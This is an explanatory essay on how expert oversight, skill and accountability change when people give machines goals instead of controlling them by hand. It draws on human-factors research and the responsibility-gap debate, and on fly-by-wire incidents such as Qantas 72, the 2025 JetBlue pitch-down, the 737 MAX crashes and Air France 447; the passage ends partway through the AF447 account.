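# Operator skill and accountability when experts specify goals instead of controlling by hand

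## What changes when an expert gives goals instead of steering

One of the oldest subjects in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is what happens to skilled workers when a machine takes over the part of the job they used to do by hand. Researchers began with process plants, aircraft and remote manipulators, and the same questions now come up in operating theatres and software teams. In all of these settings, experts can, to varying degrees, state a goal and let a computer work out how to achieve it. The computer is often better at the routine work than the expert was, but someone still has to notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time, and someone has to answer for the harm if nobody does.

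### From hands-on control to specification

In hands-on control, the operator's own movements or keystrokes produce the result directly, as when a surgeon cuts with a scalpel or a programmer types every line. In mediated control, the operator still makes each movement, but a computer translates, scales or limits it. In specification, the operator states a goal, target or constraint, and the machine chooses the actions.

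Teleoperated surgery, in which the surgeon moves instruments inside the patient from a separate console, is mediated control. The computer can shrink the surgeon's movements and filter out tremor, but the instrument follows the surgeon's hand and stops when it does. The name "surgical robot" suggests much more independence than the ordinary machines have. The surgeon directs the movements instead of giving the machine a goal, such as removing the gallbladder, and watching. Teleoperated surgery is therefore not yet specification, although some systems, most of them experimental, do carry out single steps on their own.

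A pilot in a fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers interpret the pilot's inputs and command the control surfaces electronically, moves back and forth along the scale. In many of these aircraft, the pilot uses the stick to request a manoeuvre, such as a certain rate of roll, and the computers calculate how far to move the surfaces. This is still mediated control, though the computers determine more of how the action is carried out than the computer at the surgeon's console does. With the autopilot on, the pilot sets a heading, an altitude or a whole route, which is specification. Each return from autopilot to the stick is a takeover, when a person resumes control from a machine, by choice or because the machine has handed it back.

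The user of a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software from instructions in ordinary language) can go further than either. A user who asks the agent to "make the checkout page load faster" specifies a result and lets the agent choose the files, the commands and even the test of success. The same user can also ask for one small change to one function, so the position on the scale depends on the instruction as well as the tool.

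Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied the human side of automation for decades, describes a similar ladder in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018). It runs from manual control through programmable control and "playbook" control, where the operator calls up a ready-made plan, to goal-based control. She lists robustness, the range of conditions a machine can handle, separately, which is useful because a machine can accept broad goals and still cope with only a narrow range of conditions.

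The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses a different, ten-level scale that ranks machines by who decides. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. A surgeon's console would score 1 because the surgeon makes every decision, even though every movement passes through a computer. A coding agent that asks before each command would score about 5, and the same agent allowed to run unattended would score 7 or above. Changing one menu setting can therefore greatly change the user's role, even if the instruction stays the same.

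### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did the most to describe the job that remains for the person. In the 1960s, he and William Ferrell studied how someone on Earth might operate a manipulator on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to go there and back. Operators who had to wait that long to see the effect of each movement tended to move a little, stop and look. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed giving the distant machine its own computer and sending it subgoals. The machine would run the fast loop of sensing and correcting, and the person would run a slower loop around it.

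An expert who gives goals instead of steering is exercising supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors a machine that pursues them, and intervenes when needed. In Sheridan's later account, the supervisor plans what to do, teaches the computer (by programming or instructing it), monitors the execution, intervenes if it goes wrong or finishes, and learns from the episode. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a monitor as someone who scans displays and waits for a critical event, and a supervisor as someone who may also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, direct the system to a new goal, and decide from moment to moment what to do by hand.

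In practice the two jobs overlap, and Kaber and Endsley think people are badly suited to both. Still, planning and instructing give a person opportunities to think about the task, while a job like "watch this and call someone" gives very few. How much planning an expert keeps after the handover probably matters as much as how much steering they give up.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants, is the classic account of what can go wrong. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In most plants, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

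Taking over requires manual skill, and unused skill decays. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. The fine sense of how much to adjust and when fades first, so an expert who has only watched for months may handle the plant like a beginner. If the process swings about, this expert, unlike a practised operator, also has to work out whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy.

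Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and observing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Deskilling in this sense means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it.

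Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a running picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but a person who must take over at once has no time to do so.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can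 at best judge whether they look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine failed gradually while the autopilot made up for the loss. The pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Bainbridge's main conclusion from these points is that a takeover demands more skill than routine work, because it usually comes when something unusual is wrong, yet the person taking over has had less practice and knows less about the current state. She adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the largest investment in training. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Some operators had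 evidently reached a similar view on their own. At one automated plant she knew of, the staff switched the process to manual at night unless management was present.

This argument is strongest, in process plants and elsewhere, when the process cannot wait for the operator to think. Bainbridge accepts that an operator can manage a manual shutdown if there are several minutes to think, and she calls people working without time pressure impressive problem solvers. A proposed change to a program can usually wait while someone considers it, unlike an aircraft in flight. The vigilance experiments are also less directly relevant to reviewing code, because they used quiet displays, and someone reading hundreds of lines of new code has nearly the opposite problem of too much to look at.

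Her own sources include results in favour of automation. In one pair of studies, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think. The National Research Council has little doubt that manual skills eventually fade with disuse, but it describes a case where the net effect could be good. Air traffic controllers who let a computer project flight paths may get worse at projecting them mentally and better at resolving the conflicts it shows.

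The programmer Vivek Haldar raises a broader objection in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*. He points out that programmers have always moved to higher levels of abstraction where they could safely forget what lay below, and that nobody inspects the machine code their compiler emits. On this view, some loss of skill is a normal part of progress. I think that is right for compilers, but Haldar does not claim that it already holds for most uses of coding agents, which still need someone to catch their mistakes. That puts the programmer in the position of Bainbridge's operator. The loss of skill matters if someone may have to work at the lower level again at short notice.

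### What the experiments found

People who monitor work instead of doing it are slower and worse at detecting failures and recovering from them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommended decisions. They compared five arrangements: no assistance, advice, choices that a person had to approve, choices that a person could veto, and full automation. When the expert system then failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had worked with more automation took longer. Their slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The harm was smaller with intermediate arrangements than with full automation.

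*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment to support the point that a passive monitor may still register the basic facts but understand less of how they are changing. Keeping the information on the screen would not restore that understanding. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", adds that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with a loop of information rather than a loop of control. The phrase covers both, so it can describe a person who receives every update but has no effective means of acting on any of them.

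Kaber and Endsley used a more game-like task. Thirty students watched boxes of different sizes and colours drift towards a deadline at the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they reached it. The researchers tested ten ways of dividing the work between the student and the automation. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation dropped out three times at random, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze and the researchers asked the student what was happening in the task.

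In Endsley and Kaber's (1999) *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students got through the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They let the most boxes reach the deadline when they worked entirely by hand. They did worse when they shared the job of devising strategies with the computer, which suggests that more collaboration is not always better. Help with carrying out the work improved performance only while the automation worked, and people recovered less well from a failure when they had been taken out of this part of the task.

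Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Because the studies measured different things in different units, the researchers ranked each study's conditions by how much the machine did and by their results, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation went with better routine performance (an average tau of +0.51 across 16 studies) but worse performance when people had to resume the work by hand (−0.34 across nine studies). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29 across 11 studies), though it rose in two of them.

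They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The effect was larger in a subset of six studies where automation went from helping people analyse a situation to helping them select an action, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after failure. The boundary between analysis and action selection is close to the one between mediated control and specification, because a person who states a goal lets the machine select the actions. The problem should therefore be smaller for a surgeon at a console than for a pilot on autopilot or the user of a coding agent.

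I would put less weight on the −0.90 than its size suggests, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and the same three Berlin researchers wrote both. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three aids of increasing scope with manual control. The direction is plausible and the wider set of nine studies supports it, but two related studies are not enough to show how steep the drop is in general.

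The choice of participants is another reason for doubt, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which in their view differ in kind from simple systems. Work in a nuclear control room, for example, involves colleagues, procedures and a history, and lasts longer than ten minutes. Their objection leaves open whether experts are immune, so evidence about pilots, surgeons and programmers has to come from the cases.

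*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing automation become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as the automation becomes more capable and reliable. If so, error rates and the quality of oversight tend to fall together, and the benefit of fewer errors has to be weighed against the weaker oversight.

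### A worked example with invented numbers

A small formula makes the trade-off visible. Let *e* be the chance that a task contains an error, *d* the chance that the person notices the error, and *i* the chance that the person, having noticed, stops it in time. The chance of catching an error is then *d* × *i*, and the rest get through:

$$\text{Harm per task} = e \times (1 - d \times i)$$

The numbers below are invented and describe no real aircraft, operation or program.

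| Arrangement | *e* | *d* | *i* | Harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95% |
| By specification | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40% |
| By specification, at break-even | 1.36% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95% |

When the expert controls by hand, the error rate is 5% and the expert catches 81% of errors, which leaves 0.95% uncaught. When the expert specifies goals, the machine's error rate is only 2%, but the expert catches just 30% of errors, which leaves 1.4% uncaught. Specification therefore does about 50% more harm, despite producing fewer errors. With the same 30% catch rate, it becomes safer than control by hand once the machine's error rate falls below about 1.36% (0.95% divided by 0.7). Below 0.95%, it is safer even if the expert catches no errors.

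Better oversight could also reduce harm to the level of work by hand. If the machine's error rate stays at 2%, the expert needs to catch 52.5% of errors, for example by noticing 75% and stopping 70% of those. Endsley's conundrum complicates this calculation, because the share of errors the expert notices (*d*) may fall as the machine's error rate (*e*) does. Suppose the supervisor of a machine with an error rate of 1.36% becomes less vigilant, and *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Harm rises to about 1.03%, and the break-even error rate falls to 1.25%. The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which is a large simplification if the machine's rare errors are the strange ones.

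Different factors affect *d* and *i*. For *i*, the National Research Council suggests comparing the time a person needs to recover with the time available. Automation can reduce this margin in two ways, since a controller whose skills have faded needs longer, and the denser traffic that automation permits leaves less time. With software agents, much depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, distinguishes verifiability, how easily someone can check the outcome, from reversibility, how far someone can undo it. Deleting a database, for example, may be harder to undo than drafting an email. The framework also adapts the management concept of span of control to mean the number of agents one expert can oversee before fatigue and errors set in. Giving a supervisor ten agents instead of one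 could lower *d* even if the agents themselves stay the same.

### Knowledge, control and blame

The two quantities that fall in the example are also close to the two usual conditions for blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had enough control to do otherwise. This is because blame is a response to how a person chose, and people do not choose to risk dangers they could not have known about or to allow harms they could not have stopped. These excuses do not always hold. A driver too drunk to brake has no control at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because he had control when he chose to drink.

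A supervisor with a low *d* often does not know about the error, and one with a low *i* knows but cannot act in time. Either may still be accountable, meaning they must explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Legal liability is one form of accountability, and it does not always depend on fault. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. An organisation can easily assign someone responsibility, but it is much harder to give that person enough knowledge and control to deserve it.

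Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would sometimes cause harm for which no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed. He called this a responsibility gap. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse, because each can in principle predict what the machine will do. But when a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, the manufacturer cannot foresee what it will learn, and the operator cannot foresee what it will do next. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face the gap.

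The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had nearly the opposite worry, arguing in a 2019 paper that someone does get blamed, and that it tends to be the nearest human operator. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the technological system is protected at the operator's expense. Her cases include the loss of Air France Flight 447. The two diagnoses are compatible, because an institution may want someone to take the blame even where nobody fairly deserves it, and the nearest operator is easy to find.

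In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a design standard that would prevent both outcomes. They called it "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, and gave it two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

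A system could meet both conditions even if a person only specified its goals and never controlled it by hand, while a person pressing "approve" every few seconds could fail the tracing condition by not understanding what they approve. That seems to me the account's main merit. In practice, though, tracking is hard to measure, and an organisation can appoint a person to satisfy tracing only on paper, which recreates Elish's crumple zone.

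Other philosophers deny that there is a gap to close. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that Matthias and his successors use too narrow an idea of responsibility. Holding someone responsible includes practices such as demanding an explanation, judging character and imposing a sanction, and people regularly adapt these to cases where no one foresaw the exact harm. Tigard thinks people can adapt them to new technology too. Peter Königs instead asked in 2022 what exactly would be so bad about a gap if one existed.

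On the invented figures, a hospital or airline that chose specification could have predicted about 14 harms in every 1,000 tasks, against 9 or 10 by hand, though not which tasks would go wrong. Because it knew the rate and controlled the choice, it seems fair to blame it for choosing the worse arrangement, even if the supervisor on duty had no chance to prevent the harm. Tigard's position is therefore stronger where someone has measured the rate, and Matthias's is stronger where nobody could have, for instance because the machine's behaviour has shifted since anyone last tested it. Even then, deploying a machine with an unknown error rate may itself have been reckless, depending on what testing was possible and what the alternative was.

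## Fly-by-wire controls and what happens when the flight computer is wrong

The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Its computers use a rule called a control law to turn the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces. An Airbus has several control laws because the computers can assist the pilot less as more of the equipment they depend on fails.

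### Normal law

In an older aircraft, the pilot's control column sets the angle of the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose. The same pull has a much stronger effect at high speed, and pilots learn to allow for this. In Airbus normal law, which applies when nothing important has failed, the pilot instead pulls or pushes the stick to request a load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy. The computers move the elevators as far as the current speed requires, measure the response and adjust. The pilot moves the stick sideways to request a rate of roll, so the aircraft keeps rolling until the pilot centres the stick.

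On an Airbus, a centred stick commands no roll and no change of flight path, so if the pilot lets go in a gentle climbing turn, the aircraft stays in it. The computers also trim the aircraft. In an older aircraft, the pilot does this by adjusting the tail after each change of speed so that the column needs no steady push or pull.

Automatic trim removes a clue that the aircraft is slowing down. In an older aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up as speed falls. In normal law, this growing force is absent, so a pilot who is not watching the speed display may miss the change.

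The protections exist partly for that pilot. They keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. The most important one limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a critical angle, the airflow breaks up and the wing stalls, rapidly losing lift. As the aircraft nears that angle, the computers lower the nose, so the pilot cannot stall it even by holding the stick fully back. On the A320, the computers limit bank to 67° and roll the aircraft back to 33° if the pilot releases the stick. If the speed gets too high, they raise the nose.

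Airbus (2023) compares the system, in very simplified terms, to anti-lock brakes, which let a driver stamp on the pedal without judging when the wheels will skid. An Airbus pilot can likewise pull the stick fully back to avoid a mountain without judging when the wing will stall. However, the pilot cannot exceed the limit even when it is based on a false sensor reading.

### Alternate law, direct law and Boeing's approach

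Normal law stays active after any single failure, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide from the flight-simulator project FlyByWire. The aircraft drops to alternate law after certain double failures, and to direct law after further failures.

| Law | What pulling the stick sets | Trim | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Automatic | Angle of attack, speed, bank, pitch, load factor |
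| Alternate | Load factor | Usually automatic | No full stall protection; others vary with the failure |
| Direct | Elevator angle | By hand | None |

Alternate law can feel much like normal law when the pilot raises or lowers the nose, but a pilot who keeps pulling back can now stall the aircraft. This happened on Air France Flight 447, which had reverted to alternate law, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Flying in direct law is closer to flying an older aircraft. Bainbridge's point about takeovers applies to both laws, since the pilot loses the computer's help when something has already gone wrong and may be out of practice.

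Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777 and 787, have limits too, but pilots can exceed them. If a pilot banks a 777 beyond about 35°, the computers apply a force that turns the control wheel back, but the pilot can overpower it. Near a stall, the column becomes much heavier to pull but still works. The captain's and first officer's controls also move together, so each can feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move independently, and the *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (Airbus, 2024) lists a light and an audible alert for when both pilots use them at once.

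The argument for Boeing's approach is that a pilot may have good reason to exceed a limit, for example to avoid a collision even if it bends the aircraft, or to fly safely when the computers have bad data. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes the protections as the third barrier against losing control, after the autopilot and the crew's own awareness. They are for crews who have lost track of the situation and are making the wrong inputs, and such crews are also the most likely to misuse an override. Which design is safer therefore depends on how often pilots are wrong at the limits compared with how often the sensors are.

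### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers began receiving false data. The aircraft had three data units, each measuring airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and dozens of other quantities for those computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet in clear weather. The true angle of attack was about 2°, within the A330's normal range of 1° to 10°, but many of the spikes gave it as 50.6°.

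To filter out bad readings, the flight control computers compared all three sensors. They normally then averaged sensors 1 and 2, but if either strayed far from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live readings. This worked well for an isolated spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could coincide with the return to live readings and get through. A plain average of 50.6° and 2.1° is about 26°, well into the range where the stall protection lowers the nose.

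About two minutes after the first bad data, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below level. The autopilot had already disconnected and the captain was flying by hand. He pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. Vertical acceleration, measured near the aircraft's centre of gravity, reached −0.80 g, so loose people and objects briefly fell towards the ceiling at four-fifths of normal gravity. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and people without belts were injured more often and more severely.

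A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The captain pulled back again, and his input again had no effect for at least two seconds. The aircraft lost another 400 feet.

In the earlier formula, the chance of noticing the error (*d*) was close to 1 and the chance of stopping it in time (*i*) was close to zero. A Boeing-style override might have given the captain some control sooner, but probably not soon enough to protect the people in the cabin, because the command lasted less than two seconds and he could react only once the nose was dropping. Boeing's design has not prevented such events either. In 2005 a 777 north-west of Perth pitched up without a command after a data unit treated readings from a failed accelerometer as valid.

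The Qantas crew also noticed that something was wrong but did not know what. They heard stall warnings and overspeed warnings, which point to opposite problems, and could not silence them. Fault messages scrolled past too fast to deal with, and none of those before the first pitch-down concerned the flight controls. The overhead panel had switches to turn off the faulty unit, but Airbus did not write a procedure connecting this pattern of faults with a sudden dive until after the flight.

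Three seconds into the second pitch-down, the accumulated faults put the aircraft into alternate law. Spikes of 50.6° continued for another seven minutes but did not cause a third dive, probably because the protection that had reacted to them was now off. The crew had noticed that the automatic trim was not working and thought they were in direct law. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand using the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first upset. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

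When Airbus developed the control system in 1991 and 1992, nobody found the flaw in the filter, despite peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. This is the only flight the flaw is known to have affected in more than 28 million flight hours. Investigators never established what set off the data unit's fault, but responsibility for the software is easier to place. The ATSB (2011) lists Airbus as the owner of the safety issue and records that the company redesigned the filter so that wrong data from a single unit could not make the computers respond incorrectly. Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises here, because the software did not change through experience and its designers could in principle have foreseen the case they missed.

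Safeguards against one faulty unit do not help when two go wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after it left Bilbao, and the computers used their readings instead of those from the working sensor. The stall protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew, who had more time than the Qantas crew, levelled off by holding the stick back. They then switched off one of the data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and restored normal use of the stick. An Airbus crew can thus disable a protection that is acting on false data if they identify the problem in time.

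### The JetBlue pitch-down and the A320 correction

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down on its own at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the altitude loss at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators. The pilots did not have to take over and diverted to Tampa.

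AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which convert requests from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the earlier L103+. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day because it was concerned that, in the worst case, an elevator movement nobody had commanded could overstress the aircraft's structure. From 29 November, affected aircraft could not fly until the software was replaced, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. Aviation Week's *EASA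 Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, which FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as half the world's A320-family fleet.

The official explanation, announced by Airbus (2025), was that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything else. But the article also notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the more likely cause.

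Neither explanation shows why a software update should matter, since particles strike hardware. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes two usual defences. Three channels can do the same calculation so that two can outvote one that goes wrong, and software can keep three copies of critical values and repair a damaged one. Daniels, a safety-critical software engineer who used the second method on the A380's landing gear system, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of either protection. He calls this a guess, but it would explain why going back to the old version was enough, even though the hardware and its exposure to particles had not changed.

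Investigators' 2026 publications are more cautious than Airbus's first statement. The NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January cites a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install approved later versions. The NTSB has not announced a final cause. Some passengers have sued, and AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch* reports that they dispute the radiation account and blame defective design.

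Airbus had developed L104 to improve safety by keeping the protections working after more kinds of failure. L104 also limited how far a pilot could raise the nose in alternate law, which delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back. Going back to L103+ removed a suspected cause of sudden dives but also some protection against stalls. EASA evidently thought this worthwhile, even though stalls are a more familiar danger than sudden dives.

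The flaw in L104 was present in thousands of aircraft at once, whereas one pilot's bad habit stays with that pilot. No airline could retrain thousands of crews in a weekend, but the software correction spread as widely as the flaw had. SIDC reports that by 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the correction.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, cables still connect the pilots' columns to the hydraulic system that moves the elevators, so it is not a full fly-by-wire aircraft. But a program called MCAS could push the nose down automatically based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault quickly, within about four seconds according to a US House of Representatives committee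 that investigated the crashes. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by producing only the nose-down movement, without the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the false reading set off in the real cockpits. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. In effect, the assessment used values of *d* and *i* measured under much easier conditions than those of a real failure.

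### The safety record

These failures need to be weighed against the accidents that the protections prevent. Loss of control in flight is the most common kind of fatal airliner accident, accounting for 32% of the total between 2005 and 2025, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). Flying a working aircraft into the ground and running off the runway accounted for 18% each. Airbus calculates that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 90% lower on fly-by-wire aircraft than on others. It reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents involving its own aircraft in the last ten years, although about every two years one of its aircraft has a significant upset that could have led to such an accident.

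If fly-by-wire has made pilots worse at noticing errors or slower to intervene, the 90% figure already includes the resulting harm, because it measures accidents rather than machine errors. The computer-caused pitch-downs on Flight 72 and the JetBlue flight injured about 140 people in total and killed nobody, whereas a loss-of-control crash often kills everyone on board.

It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from the protections. Airbus sells these aircraft, and neither of its publications gives the accident and flight counts behind the percentage. Both also use the same figure, but for different comparisons. *Safety Beyond Standard* compares fly-by-wire aircraft with all others, including the jets of the 1950s and 1960s. *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* compares the fourth generation of airliners, which has flight envelope protection, with the third, which began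 in the early 1980s. The second comparison is fairer because third-generation aircraft already had screens in place of many dials and flight management computers for navigation.

Airbus credits those two changes, along with terrain warning systems, with a large fall in crashes into the ground. Those improvements should have had less effect on loss of control. But pilot training, weather information and airlines' flight monitoring also improved over the same decades, and newer aircraft fly for a different mix of airlines than older ones. The two MAX crashes are presumably counted among crashes of aircraft without fly-by-wire, even though software acting on a false reading set them off. The evidence makes a substantial benefit very likely, but it does not show that the protections alone account for the full 90%.

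Protections also help only while they are working. In December 2014 the crew of Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320, apparently cut the power to two flight computers while trying to clear a recurring fault message. The aircraft switched to alternate law and stalled, and all 162 people on board died. Airbus has since reworded the on-screen procedure so that crews are less likely to reset both computers at once.

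A broader remedy is to make the automation disconnect less often. One upgrade keeps the autopilot running through many faults that used to disconnect it, and Airbus puts the reduction in such disconnections at 70%. Crews therefore face fewer sudden takeovers, but those that remain will tend to involve worse combinations of failures, and fewer pilots will have been through one before.

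## Air France Flight 447: the takeover, the crash and the courts

Air France Flight 447 crashed after one of these rare takeovers. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at 02:10:05 UTC, and the flight recorders stopped at 02:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, so investigators could not reconstruct what the pilots had done until 2011.

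The BEA published its final report in July 2012. The agency investigates only to improve safety, and the report states that it does not aim to apportion blame or liability. The French courts considered that question separately, and none convicted anyone until 2026.

### The crew before the failure

The flight was long enough to need three pilots so that each could rest. At about 02:00 the captain, who had almost 11,000 hours of experience, left two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The copilot monitoring him was 37, had 6,547 hours and held a management post at the airline's operations centre. The captain had implied that the less experienced copilot was in charge, but he did not say so in front of both of them, and he left no instructions for the band of tropical storms ahead.

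The flying pilot was uneasy about the storms. He wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At 02:08 the monitoring pilot suggested a turn to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and the crew slowed the aircraft slightly. Neither of them mentioned that ice might cause them to lose their speed readings.

Both copilots were in practice according to their records, but BEA found that neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The flying pilot had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but these included only 16 landings and 18 take-offs, and the autopilot does most of the flying in between on long-haul flights.

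### Four minutes and 23 seconds

An airliner's pitot probes are forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer calculates the plane's speed by comparing this with the pressure of the surrounding air. The probes are heated, but in some high clouds ice crystals enter a tube faster than the heater can melt them. The ice blocks the tube, and the measured speed drops sharply. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

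On Flight 447 the crystals probably blocked all three probes. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law, in which a pilot can stall the aircraft. Automatic thrust control stopped a few seconds later.

The flying pilot announced that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick almost from one side to the other to level the wings. He also pulled back, and within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11° above the horizon. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A synthetic voice called out "stall" twice, briefly.

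At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds, and then that they were in alternate law. He began to read out fault messages. At 02:10:27, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's retelling of the report, he saw that they were climbing and twice told his colleague to go back down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

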